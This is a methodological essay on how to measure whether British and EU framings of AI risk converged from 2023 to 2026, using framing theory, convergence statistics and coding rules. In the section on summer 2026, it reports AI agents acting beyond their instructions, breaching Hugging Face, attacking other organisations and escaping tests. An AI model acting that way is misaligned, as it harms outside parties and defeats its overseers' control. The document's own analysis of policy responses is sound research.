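# How to tell whether national framings of AI risk are converging, tested on Britain and the European Union, 2023 to 2026

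## What is being compared, and why Britain and the EU make a good test

Governments describe the dangers of artificial intelligence differently in their strategies, laws, speeches and statements to parliament. One may focus on cyber-attacks and weapons, another on discrimination and damage to elections. Officials and commentators often claim that these descriptions are growing more alike or drifting apart. Checking such a claim requires first deciding what a description of risk consists of and what it would mean for two of them to come closer. Britain and the European Union are a convenient test because both have written at length about advanced AI since 2023 while building quite different institutions to deal with it, and both faced the same series of accidents in the summer of 2026.

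### The four parts of a frame

A risk framing is the way a government selects and presents AI risks. It covers what the danger is, what causes it, why it matters and what should be done. These four parts come from *Framing*, by the American communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). He argued that writers frame an issue by making some of its features prominent, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Journalists treated a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned it as atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side.

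Entman calls prominence salience. Writers can make a point more salient through placement, repetition, or association with symbols their readers already know. Omissions also matter, because a reader who sees only one account of a problem has little to compare it with. Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary analysis of the AI strategies of 86 countries, found that a typical strategy combines several frames. Salience in such a text is therefore a matter of how much of its emphasis each frame receives.

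Matthes et al. (2008) identified frames in *The New York Times*'s coverage of biotechnology by looking for particular problems, causes, judgements and remedies that keep appearing together across many texts. "Loss of control" is a topic, and it becomes a frame in this sense when texts repeatedly pair it with a remedy, such as testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).

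A short passage in the introduction to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) has all four parts. That paper founded the body that tests frontier AI for the British government. The EU passage, taken from the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the binding articles of an EU law. Recital 110 sets out the legislators' account of "systemic risk", the kind of risk that brings extra duties for the most capable models.

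| Part | British passage, November 2023 | EU passage, recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People misuse AI for cyber-attacks or chemical weapons; chatbots give harmful advice; false content erodes trust; humanity loses control of advanced systems | Major accidents; disruption of critical sectors; harm to public health, democratic processes and security; illegal, false or discriminatory content |
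| Cause | "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe" | The capability and reach of models, together with misuse, unreliability, autonomy, access to tools and the way developers release them |
| Moral judgement | The harm could be catastrophic and permanent, and AI ought to develop "safely and responsibly" | "threats to democratic values and human rights" |
| Remedy | Understand the systems first, then let that knowledge inform regulation | None in the recital |

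These two passages arrange their risks differently, though a keyword search would rate them as similar because both mention control, cyber-attacks, weapons and disinformation. British ministers put loss of control last in their list and go straight from it to the case for a new institute. In the recital, it is one item in a long list, next to bias and privacy. Entman allowed that a frame in a given text may lack one or more of the four parts. The recital's remedy cell is empty because the remedies are in the Act's articles, so a coder who read only recital 110 would wrongly conclude that the EU wanted no action.

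### Likelihood, policy preference and public opinion

A government can give a danger great prominence without thinking it likely. When the British institute opened in November 2023, the news site BusinessCloud described its remit as running from social harms such as bias to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", humanity losing control of AI completely. That risk was included because it was severe, so the attention ministers gave it is very weak evidence of how likely they thought it was. Likewise, a later rise in talk about control would not prove that anyone in government had changed their estimate of the likelihood.

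Policy preference is harder to separate from framing, because the remedy is part of the frame. In November 2026, for example, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that frontier models were advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. They wanted legislation, including powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Less than three weeks later, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, also spoke of the risks as real, but said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing them go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The MPs and the minister broadly agreed on the problem but differed widely on the remedy. A single score for agreement would obscure this difference, which is a good reason to record the frame's four parts separately. Governments can also choose the same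 remedy for different problems. Two might both require companies to report incidents, one for national security and the other to protect consumers.

Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not establish its influence on the audience, though he thought that influence could be large. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it. Surveys would be needed to find out whether a British or EU document has influenced public opinion. Entman also distinguished the frames in a communicator's head from those in the text. A comparison of documents covers only the text, so it cannot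 show what ministers privately believe.

### Convergence and its neighbours

Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill, in *State of the art*, a review of research on environmental policy, adopt a definition by the political scientist Daniel Drezner: convergence is "the tendency of policies to grow more alike". The important word is "grow". Similarity describes two governments at one date, while convergence describes a change between dates. If B(t) is the share of emphasis that British documents give to some frame in year t, and E(t) the EU share, the distance between them is

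d(t) = |B(t) − E(t)|

Britain and the EU are similar on a frame in 2026 if d(2026), the distance between their emphasis on it, is small. They have converged if d(2026) is smaller than d(2023). In a hypothetical case, loss of control has 30 percent of the emphasis in Britain and 10 percent in the EU in 2023, and 50 and 30 percent in 2026. Both governments have moved 20 points in the same direction, so they are as far apart as before. If the 2026 shares were instead 30 and 25 percent, they would have converged even though Britain had not moved. Researchers have several other ways to compute the distance, but all of them need at least two dates to show convergence.

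The definition does not specify what causes convergence. *Diffusion*, in the narrower sense that Holzinger and colleagues describe, happens when governments voluntarily take up ideas or policies they have learned about from one another. *Harmonisation* happens when a shared binding rule obliges them to act alike. Governments may also arrive at similar policies separately because they face similar problems, or because a stronger party requires it in return for money or membership. Diffusion does not guarantee convergence, since governments often alter what they borrow. The environmental research found that all of these causes contributed. One comparison in the review followed 22 policy innovations across 43 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found that convergence peaked around the two large United Nations environmental conferences of 1972 and 1992.

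Britain and the EU make a better test than, say, France and Germany. The AI Act binds both France and Germany, so any similarity in their law is close to automatic. Britain has left the EU, and its Parliament does not have to follow the Act, though British companies that sell in the EU have to take it into account. If Britain and the EU have converged, direct harmonisation is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

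Telling diffusion from separate responses is much harder, and recital 110 shows signs of both. The legislators credited unnamed "international approaches" with identifying risks of misuse and of control, which looks like diffusion. Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 may have been one of these, but the wording is too general to confirm it. The EU also had its own reasons to address the subject. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, the first draft did not cover general-purpose models, which were added as generative AI spread.

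### Where a framing can be observed

A government shows what it thinks the danger is through its words (strategies, speeches, answers to journalists), the institutions it sets up and the tasks it gives them, the laws it passes, and its practice, meaning whether officials act on those laws. These four layers need not move together. Early comparisons of environmental regulation, recounted by Holzinger and colleagues, found that industrial countries with very different styles of regulating picked out much the same risks for state action, a pattern described as "different styles, similar content".

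A similar pattern may hold for AI. The law firm Slaughter and May's *AI update for 2026* (2026) says that regulators worldwide share concerns about AI risks, but their rules vary significantly. It places the EU at the comprehensive end of the range, the United States at the light end, and Britain arguably in between. Two careful researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of governments if one read only speeches and the other only statutes.

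The layers also change at different speeds. A minister can reword a phrase overnight, but more than five years passed between the Commission's draft of the AI Act in April 2021 and the start of its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. The Act's wording dates from 2024, so some of the difference between it and a British statement from autumn 2026 will come from the gap in time.

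### The two cases from 2023 to 2026

Britain first set out its approach in a white paper, a formal statement of government policy, which left AI to the existing regulators of each sector. The government then set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test the most advanced systems, and stated in its founding paper that the institute was not a regulator. The technology secretary told the chair of a House of Lords committee in a letter that the institute had grown out of the Frontier AI Taskforce (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office.

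The EU chose to legislate. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the stages in which the AI Act took effect. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity. In the Act's text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference to the AI Office means the Commission.

| Date | Britain | European Union |
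|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The government publishes its AI white paper | Negotiations on the AI Act continue |
| Oct.–Nov. 2023 | The Prime Minister announces AISI on 26 October; the Bletchley Park summit follows | |
| Dec. 2023–Jan. 2024 | | Negotiators agree on the AI Act; the Commission provides for the AI Office on 24 January |
| July–Aug. 2024 | Labour replaces the Conservatives in government | The AI Act enters into force on 1 August |
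| February 2025 | The government renames AISI the AI Security Institute | The Act's bans on certain practices begin to apply |
| August 2025 | | The Act's provisions on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| Summer 2026 | Companies and AISI report incidents with AI agents | The Commission follows the same incidents; the AI Office's enforcement powers begin on 2 August |
| September 2026 | The AI minister reports to Parliament on 7 September | A Commission spokesperson comments on the same day |
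| October 2026 | The minister announces further measures; the government tables a clause on AI companies | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Nov.–Dec. 2026 | MPs call for legislation; the Business Secretary doubts that a domestic law would remove the risks | The Commission prepares formal investigations |

Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the British clause of October would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause makes a simple contrast between an EU that legislates and a Britain that relies on voluntary measures less safe than it was in 2024.

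The EU is not a nation, so the phrase "national framing" fits it loosely. It belongs in the comparison because EU bodies make the decisions on advanced AI that in Britain fall to ministers and Parliament, and their officials explain those decisions in public. But the AI Act has no single author. The Commission drafted it, and then the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, fought over its scope and enforcement until they reached a compromise. One would expect a long list, such as the one in recital 110, in a text that several parties had to accept.

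EU politicians and officials differed again in September 2026. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen planned to bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, while a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed that the EU had the legal powers it needed but wanted the AI Office to have more political backing, money and expertise.

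The division of powers inside the EU can also be mistaken for a framing. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) opens with the functioning of the internal market, where the EU can legislate. If EU documents discuss intelligence and defence less than British ones do, it may be because the EU has no authority there. French or German documents might fill some of the gap, but adding them would change what is being compared.

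Britain comes closer than the EU to having a single position, but it does not fully have one. A Conservative government published the founding paper of 2023, and a Labour government made the statements of 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. It is safer to compare ministers with the Commission, and committees of MPs with the European Parliament, than to treat "Britain" and "Europe" as if each held a single view.

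### The incidents of summer 2026

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. In 2026 several took serious actions that the people running them had not intended. On 7 September the British AI minister told Parliament of cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, all of them began in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and existing good practice in security would almost certainly have prevented them. The incidents still affected outsiders. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations. Google disclosed a similar case in September.

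Officials in Brussels spoke about the same kind of event on the same day as the British minister. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said an episode in May involving a German website was not the first loss of control over AI agents. The two sides also sounded alike in October. In a second statement, the British minister wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that the country had to prepare for agents that "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Two days later, Euronews quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

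This is close to a natural experiment for studying convergence. Britain and the EU were responding to the same kind of accident, at the same companies, within a few months, so differences in their responses cannot come from differences in the news. But a common shock also makes everyone talk about the same thing for a while. Similar statements in September and October 2026 show convergence only if the two sides were further apart before, and the similarity could fade as news coverage declines.

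The shock also affected the two sides somewhat differently. AISI had to stop and investigate an incident of its own and publish an account of it, so the British government was one of the operators whose agents had misbehaved. The EU's new enforcement powers began during the affair, and Virkkunen was announcing their use when she spoke of human control. Her officials also had a statute they could try to apply, the AI Act. Whether it covers a model that escapes from a test is disputed, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) shows, but people familiar with the matter have suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment by the companies. That gives the Commission a legal reason to describe the problem as a matter of corporate compliance. The British minister had no such law to apply, so he was freer to describe it in terms of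 public safety and national security.

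## Turning convergence into a number

The distance d(t) between British and EU emphasis on a frame is the simplest number to calculate. But most research on convergence compares twenty or more countries, and researchers have developed several other measures for those comparisons. Knill (2005), in *Introduction*, warned that results can vary greatly with the type of convergence a researcher investigates.

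### Four measures

Four measures of convergence are in common use, each named after a Greek letter. *Is there convergence in convergence research?* (Heichel, Pape and Sommerer, 2005) discusses them in an overview of empirical studies, and the EU agency Eurofound calculates all four in its monitoring tool. In the formulas below, xᵢ(t) is the score of government i at time t, x̄(t) is the average score and N is the number of governments.

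*Sigma-convergence* is a fall in the spread of the scores. Researchers measure the spread with the standard deviation, σ, or with the coefficient of variation, CV, which is the standard deviation divided by the average:

σ(t) = √[ Σ (xᵢ(t) − x̄(t))² / N ]

CV(t) = σ(t) / x̄(t)

Dividing by the average makes it possible to compare things measured in different units, such as lead in petrol and noise from lorries. It also means the CV can fall because the average has risen, even if the countries are no closer together.

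*Beta-convergence* occurs when laggards change faster than leaders. The idea comes from economics, where researchers ask whether poor economies grow faster than rich ones. Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger, in *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence*, adapted it to policy by regressing each country's change on its starting level:

Δxᵢ = c + b · xᵢ(t₀) + eᵢ

Here c is a constant and eᵢ is the error. For emphasis scores, a negative slope b means that governments with low starting scores gained on the others. (In the tables of Knill and colleagues the signs run the other way, so a positive coefficient means catching up.)

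*Gamma-convergence* is a change in the ranking. If p is the number of country pairs that kept the same order between two dates and q the number that swapped, then

γ = (p − q) / (p + q)

A value of 1 means that no pair changed order, and lower values mean more reordering. The name is a little misleading, because countries can change rank without becoming more alike.

*Delta-convergence* is a shrinking distance to a model policy m:

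δ(t) = Σ |xᵢ(t) − m(t)|

In *Theoretical framework*, Holzinger and Knill allow the model to be the best, worst or average country. Liefferink (2009) used the strictest policy in the sample at the time, so the target moved whenever a country adopted a stricter one.

None of these measures implies the others. Knill and colleagues applied the first three to 21 environmental standards and taxes in 24 countries. In several cases, including lead in petrol and noise from lorries, laggards caught up and the ranking changed without a matching fall in the CV. For household electricity taxes, the ranking changed, but the spread did not shrink and laggards did not catch up.

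### What survives with two governments

With only Britain (B) and the EU (E), most of this apparatus collapses into the gap between them. The standard deviation becomes half the gap, and the CV becomes the gap divided by the sum of the scores:

σ = |B − E| / 2

CV = |B − E| / (B + E)

Some software divides by N − 1 instead of N, which gives about 0.71 of the gap rather than half. The choice doesn't affect whether the spread has grown or shrunk.

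Beta-convergence has a more awkward problem. A straight line always passes exactly through two points, so the regression fits perfectly whatever happened. Its slope is the difference between the two changes divided by the difference between the two starting scores, and it follows that

B(t₁) − E(t₁) = (1 + b) · (B(t₀) − E(t₀))

The gap therefore shrinks only if b lies between −2 and 0, and it closes completely at −1. Below −2, the side that started lower overtakes the other by so much that the two end up further apart than they began, even though a negative slope counts as beta-convergence.

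Researchers often report a standardised version of the slope, on a scale from −1 to 1. With two cases it can only be −1 or 1, or undefined if both changed by the same amount. In the environmental data, Knill and colleagues could use limits on carbon monoxide from cars in the 1970s from only two countries, France and the United States. They reported −1.00, the most extreme divergence possible, but wrote that the development "can hardly be interpreted" with so few cases.

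With only two governments, the ranking either stays the same or reverses, so γ is 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. A move from (51, 49) to (49, 51) gets the same value as a move from (90, 10) to (10, 90).

Delta-convergence also reduces to the gap between the two governments, and so adds no information, unless the model comes from outside the pair. If the leader is the model, its own distance is zero and the laggard's distance is the gap. If the average is the model, each government's distance is half the gap.

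### Two invented examples

Suppose researchers have measured what percentage of its emphasis each side gave to loss of control in 2023 and 2026. The British score comes first in each pair.

| Measure | Example 1: (20, 10) to (40, 30) | Example 2: (40, 10) to (20, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 10 to 10 | 30 to 40 |
| Standard deviation | 5 to 5 | 15 to 20 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.33 to 0.14 | 0.60 to 0.50 |
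| Slope b | 0 | −2.33 |
| γ | 1 | −1 |

In the first example, both governments talk much more about loss of control in 2026 than in 2023, but the gap between them is unchanged. The CV still falls by more than half, because the average has risen from 15 to 35. There is a case for this result, since Britain gave the subject twice as much emphasis as the EU did in 2023 and only a third more in 2026. A reader of the documents might well feel that they had become more alike.

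But the CV has a serious flaw when the scores are shares of a whole. If the researchers measured the emphasis on everything except loss of control, the scores would be (80, 90) and then (60, 70). The gap would still be 10 at both dates, but the CV would rise from 0.06 to 0.08. The same documents would show convergence or divergence depending on whether the researchers counted the emphasis on loss of control or on everything else. The gap in percentage points does not have this problem, so it is the better main measure for shares of emphasis.

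The second example is more misleading. The EU starts 30 points behind Britain and rises by 50 while Britain falls by 20, so the slope shows strong catching up. But the EU ends 40 points ahead, so the gap has grown. The CV also falls, again because the average is higher. A researcher who reported only beta-convergence and the CV would wrongly conclude from both measures that the gap had narrowed.

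### Degree, direction and scope

*Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) separates three aspects of convergence that a single claim tends to conflate. The *degree* of convergence is how much similarity has increased, which the paper measures by the fall in the standard deviation. Its *direction* is whether the average has moved up or down, and its *scope* is how many countries and policies are involved.

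They combine degree and direction in a table of possible outcomes. The first example correctly falls under "No convergence or divergence, but common movement in the same direction". In the second example, both the standard deviation and the average have risen, which their table interprets as divergence with common movement in the same direction. That is wrong here, because Britain moved down and the EU moved up. With two cases, reporting each government's change separately easily avoids this mistake.

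Averages can mislead in larger samples too. Holzinger (2006), in *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis*, gives the example of limits on coliform bacteria in bathing water. Only two countries had a limit in 1970, but seventeen had one by 2000. Most of the newcomers had chosen the weaker limit of 10,000 per 100 millilitres, so the average rose from 1,000 to 8,000. Holzinger regards this as a move towards stricter policy, even though the average limit became weaker, because a weak limit is stricter than none.

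Describing the direction of convergence as upward or downward also requires deciding which end of the scale is the top. This is usually clear for pollution, but Holzinger and Knill point out that it is much less clear for media regulation, where restricting harmful content competes with freedom of information. Emphasis on loss of control is also hard to rank, because some people would welcome more of it and others would see it as a distraction from discrimination or damage to elections. It is safer to report whether the emphasis increased or decreased without calling either change an improvement.

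With only two countries, scope can mean the number of frames that converge instead of the number of countries. An average over ten frames might hide the fact that the gap narrowed on three of them. Convergence varied a great deal within the environmental data. On Holzinger's index of convergence, where 1 would be a move from no similarity to complete similarity, the presence of policies scored 0.44 where a binding international rule existed, while the exact settings of policies unrelated to trade scored only 0.05.

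### Comparing governments pair by pair

The standard deviation and the CV need numerical scores, so they cannot be used for questions such as whether a government has a testing institute, or whether it regulates through licences or voluntary agreements. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, used a method that works for such questions. They treated each pair of countries as a case, so 24 countries gave them 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 cases.

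For every pair they asked up to three questions about each of 40 policies: whether both countries had the policy, whether they used the same instrument, and how close their numerical limits were. A match on the first or second question scored 1 and a mismatch 0. For the limits they used a sliding scale, equivalent to

s = 1 − |xᵢ − xⱼ| / D

where D is the largest distance in the sample, with the top and bottom tenths of the values cut off to reduce the effect of outliers. Not every policy had an instrument or a limit that could be compared, so the maximum was 89 points. Convergence was the change in a pair's percentage of that maximum over a decade. Average similarity rose from 4 percent in 1970 to 56 percent in 2000. By then it was much higher for the presence of policies (65 percent) than for their exact limits (33 percent).

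Britain and the EU form a single pair, so there is no set of pairs to average or run a regression on. The method is still useful because it puts unlike items, such as a mandate, a legal duty and a percentage of emphasis, on one scale from 0 to 1. But D has to come from outside the sample, because the largest distance in a sample of two is the distance between those two, and s would be 0 at every date until they became identical. For shares of emphasis, D can be 100.

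The method also requires a rule for comparing two countries that both lack a policy. For example, two governments might both have had no institute for testing AI in 2020. Holzinger found that the choice of rule could reverse the result. When she counted two countries without a policy as dissimilar, the similarity of the environmental field rose from 0.03 in 1970 to 0.65 in 2000. When she counted them as similar, it fell from 0.82 to 0.74, which looked like slight divergence even though governments had adopted one another's kinds of policy over those thirty years. She preferred the first rule because there is nothing to compare when neither country has a policy.

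The gap between shares of emphasis follows the opposite rule. Two governments that never mention loss of control have a gap of 0 on that frame, so they count as alike. If they later give it 30 and 20 percent of their emphasis, the gap grows to 10 points, which counts as divergence even though both have taken up a subject that neither used to discuss. Such cases are worth reporting separately as joint adoption of a frame.

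Saturation also makes later convergence look weaker, because policies that are already identical cannot converge further but still count in the calculation. In the 1990s the score for the presence of policies was 0.35 with these policies included and 0.51 without them. A comparison of British and EU framing would have the same weakness if it included many points on which both agreed from the start, such as the danger of cyber-attacks.

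### Choices that can decide the answer

The choice of start date can reverse the result. Suppose the gap on some frame was 12 points in 2023, 25 in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 15 in 2026. Britain and the EU have diverged by 3 points since 2023 but converged by 10 since 2024. The choice of first document can have a similar effect. A study could take its first British score from the white paper of March 2023 or from the founding paper of the AI Safety Institute eight months later, when ministers were making the case for a body to study extreme risks. The two papers had different purposes and could easily give different scores.

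The choice of end date also affects the result. A series that stops in October 2026 ends just after the summer's incidents with AI agents, which gave British and EU officials an immediate reason to talk about control. The best safeguard is to calculate the gap for every year, publish the whole series and check whether the conclusion holds when the start or end date changes.

A longer period than 2023 to 2026 would help, but is not yet available. Holzinger recommends intervals of five or ten years for policies, because governments do not change them annually. The short period is less of a problem for rhetoric than for law, because speeches change faster than statutes.

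Scales other than percentage points and ratios can distort the comparison too. Some researchers give each document a category, such as "low" or "high" emphasis. If "high" begins at 25 percent, scores of 24 and 26 count as different while scores of 26 and 90 count as the same, so a change of 2 points can create or remove a difference. Counting mentions instead of shares is also misleading, because a government can double its mentions of a risk by publishing a longer strategy.

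For delta-convergence, the choice of model policy can determine the result. In the second invented example, (40, 10) to (20, 60), if the model is 50 percent emphasis, the two distances from it add up to 50 in 2023 (10 + 40) and 40 in 2026 (30 + 10), which is convergence. If the model is 30 percent, the total rises from 30 to 40, which is divergence. Nobody has established the right amount of emphasis on loss of control, so any number chosen as the model would be arbitrary. An outside text that both sides have accepted, such as the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit, would be easier to defend as a model, but the result would show movement towards that text and not necessarily towards each other.

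### When both respond to the same event

The incidents of summer 2026 put Britain and the EU under the same pressure at the same time, so any new similarity may come from what Holzinger and Knill call independent problem-solving, in which neither influences the other.

A simple model shows what such a shock does to the measures. Let S(t) be its strength, b and e the emphasis each side would give to the frame without it, and k the sensitivity of each side:

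B(t) = b + k_B · S(t)

E(t) = e + k_E · S(t)

If Britain and the EU are equally sensitive to a shock, it doesn't change the gap between them, but equal sensitivity is a strong assumption. Suppose a shock moved Britain from 30 to 50 and the EU, which reacted more strongly, from 10 to 40. The gap would halve, from 20 to 10, even though neither side had influenced the other. A gap that stays narrow for a year or two after the shock is much better evidence of a lasting change.

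Other countries can help to interpret a narrowing gap. Suppose that American emphasis on loss of control rose from 20 to 45 over the same period. The United States' distances from Britain and the EU would each fall from 10 to 5. All three distances would then have halved, which suggests a cause that affected everyone. If American emphasis had stayed at 20, a cause particular to Britain and the EU would be more likely, though they might only have been more alarmed by the same news.

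Subtracting the American change from both the British and EU scores, as one might subtract a control group's result in an experiment, would leave the gap between them unchanged, because the same number would come off both. The reference country is useful for explaining the gap but not for measuring its size.

The United States is an obvious comparison but an imperfect one. The companies at the centre of the incidents are American, and the US government may influence Britain and the EU at the same time, which would make it a possible cause of their convergence. Adding countries such as Canada and Japan would make the test less dependent on one government's politics. With five governments there are ten pairs, so one can check whether the gap between Britain and the EU shrank more than the other nine.

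Holzinger and colleagues included a separate term for each decade in their regressions to account for common shocks, meaning anything that affected all countries at once, such as the worldwide rise of environmentalism in the 1970s. They had 828 observations, one for each of 276 country pairs in each of three decades.

Researchers should not combine reference countries with Britain and the EU in a single measure of spread, because adding one country can reverse the result. In data on the sulphur content of gas oil, Holzinger found that the coefficient of variation for 17 countries rose from 0.77 to 0.98 during the 1990s, but fell from 0.49 to 0.18 when Bulgaria was excluded. Researchers should therefore choose the reference countries before seeing the results, and report the gap between Britain and the EU separately.

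### Testing for influence instead of falling variance

The political scientists Thomas Plümper and Christina Schneider (2009), in *The Analysis of Policy Convergence*, objected to using a fall in variance to test theories of convergence, because such theories usually predict convergence only among certain countries, under certain conditions. A theory about EU membership, for instance, predicts nothing about Mexico. If EU members moved together towards a point far from everyone else, the theory would be correct, but the variance of the whole sample could rise. Variance can also fall for reasons unrelated to the theory, such as a common shock.

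Their remedy is to model the process that the theory describes. If the theory says that governments influence one another, the test should be whether one government's policy depends on what others did earlier. A common way to do this is a spatial-lag regression, in which the earlier policies of other countries help to predict each country's present policy. For Britain and the EU, a minimal version would be

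B(t) = a_B + ρ · E(t − 1) + S(t) + error

E(t) = a_E + ρ · B(t − 1) + S(t) + error

The a terms are constants, S(t) is the effect of events common to both sides that year, and ρ is each side's influence on the other. A positive ρ would mean that more emphasis on loss of control in Brussels one year tended to produce more in London the next, and vice versa.

Two cases are too few to estimate this model. Annual scores from 2023 to 2026 give three usable years, because the first year has no predecessor, and two cases over three years make six observations. The model has five quantities to estimate (two constants, ρ and two year effects, with the third year as the baseline). Allowing the EU's influence on Britain to differ from Britain's on the EU adds a sixth, and the equations will then fit the data perfectly whether or not any influence exists. Monthly scores would add observations, but ministers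 do not publish strategies every month, and successive statements from the same office are hardly independent. Adding many reference countries would help more.

The objection still applies when the regression cannot be run. A smaller gap between Britain and the EU would show that they had grown more alike on that measure, but not why. Useful evidence of the cause would be a British paper that cites the AI Act, a Commission text that adopts British wording, or drafts that change after a meeting between officials.

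## Choosing documents and coding them by hand

Every measure of convergence needs scores, such as the percentage of a government's emphasis that goes to one framing. Researchers can get these scores by having people read documents and record what each passage contains. They first choose the documents, match them by genre, author and date, and split them into passages. They then write a codebook, train coders and test whether the coders agree before coding everything and adding up the results. A poor choice at any step can make a gap appear between Britain and the EU or hide one that exists.

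### Deciding which documents count

Researchers should write down the rule for including documents before they read any, or they may choose the speeches that fit their expectations. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) includes only documents that are strictly about AI and cover a whole country. It excludes digital strategies with a section on AI, and plans for a single sector, such as the Canadian defence ministry's AI strategy.

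Faveri and Bhasin's rule for choosing documents is clear enough for someone else to apply, but it affects the findings. National security was a goal in only 15 of the 74 national strategies they coded. They suggest that this may be because governments deal with it in separate security strategies, which the rule excluded.

International declarations are among the documents to leave out. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) excludes them because it studies what each government tells its domestic audience. Britain and the EU also both accepted the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit, so including it would add identical passages to both sides and make them look more alike than their own documents do.

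Language also limits what researchers can include. The easiest solution is to leave out texts they cannot read, but that excludes some countries from the comparison. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), which compares strategies from the Gulf, used professional translations of the Arabic documents and checked them by translating them back into Arabic. EU institutions publish their main documents in English, so language is a small problem when comparing the EU with Britain, unless the comparison also covers member states.

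### Speeches against statutes

A document's genre can affect its score as much as policy does. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) graded how prominent safety was in African governments' AI strategies and, separately, in their speeches and press releases. Of the nine countries in both sets, four scored lower in speeches and press releases than in strategies (Ethiopia fell from medium-high to low), four scored the same and one scored higher. Iluobe and Selvan warn of an "abundance bias" in strategies, which often contain more aspirations than a government can carry out soon.

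Comparing documents of different genres can make similar countries look different. Ghana and Rwanda both scored medium-high in their strategies and medium in their speeches, so a researcher who compared Ghana's strategy with Rwanda's speeches would wrongly conclude that the two countries differ.

Changing the types of document compared from one year to the next can create a false trend. Suppose Britain and the EU both give loss of control 30 percent of their emphasis in speeches and 10 percent in legislation, and neither changes between 2023 and 2026. If a researcher compares a speech from each in 2023, there is no gap. If the researcher then compares a British speech with an EU statute in 2026, the gap is 20 percentage points. The framings appear to diverge only because the researcher replaced the EU speech with a statute.

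Speeches and statutes differ in this way because they have different purposes. A minister with ten minutes to speak will pick a few dangers that interest the audience. A statute has to define its terms, set out duties and penalties, and specify who enforces them, so most of its passages mention no danger. Counting only the passages that mention a risk helps, but drafters also tend to list every risk they want the law to cover, which lowers each risk's share.

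The closest British and EU counterparts still differ somewhat:

| British document | Closest EU document | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| White paper or strategy | Commission communication or action plan | The Commission has to consider 27 member states |
| Minister's statement to Parliament | Commissioner's statement to the European Parliament | A commissioner does not sit in the Parliament |
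| Report by a committee of MPs | Report by a committee of the European Parliament | The EU committee may be amending a draft law |
| Bill and its explanatory notes | Regulation and its recitals | The recitals are part of the law, but the notes are not |

The documents in each pair should also date from the same few months. If a Commission speech from May 2026 were paired with a British statement from October 2026, only the British statement could reflect the summer's incidents with AI agents.

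### Splitting texts into passages

Coders can assign codes to whole documents, paragraphs, sentences or shorter stretches of text. Faveri and Bhasin recorded whether each strategy contained a code anywhere, while Siddiqui and colleagues coded individual stretches of text. The choice matters most for long lists, such as the list of dangers in recital 110 of the AI Act. Loss of control appears in 100 percent of the recital's passages if coders treat the recital as one passage, but in only a small fraction if they treat each danger as a separate passage.

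Passages often contain several frames, so researchers need to decide whether to calculate each frame's share of passages or its share of codes. Suppose a strategy has 50 passages, 10 of which mention loss of control, and coders assign 80 codes in all. Loss of control appears in 20 percent of the passages but accounts for 12.5 percent of the codes. The share of codes is closer to a measure of relative emphasis, because the shares of all the frames add up to 100 percent. However, it falls when a government mentions other risks more often, even if it mentions loss of control just as often as before.

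### Writing the codebook

A codebook tells coders how to assign passages to categories. The manual behind *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) gave each category a definition, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and example text. An entry for loss of control might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | An AI system acts in ways that the people responsible for it did not intend and may be unable to stop |
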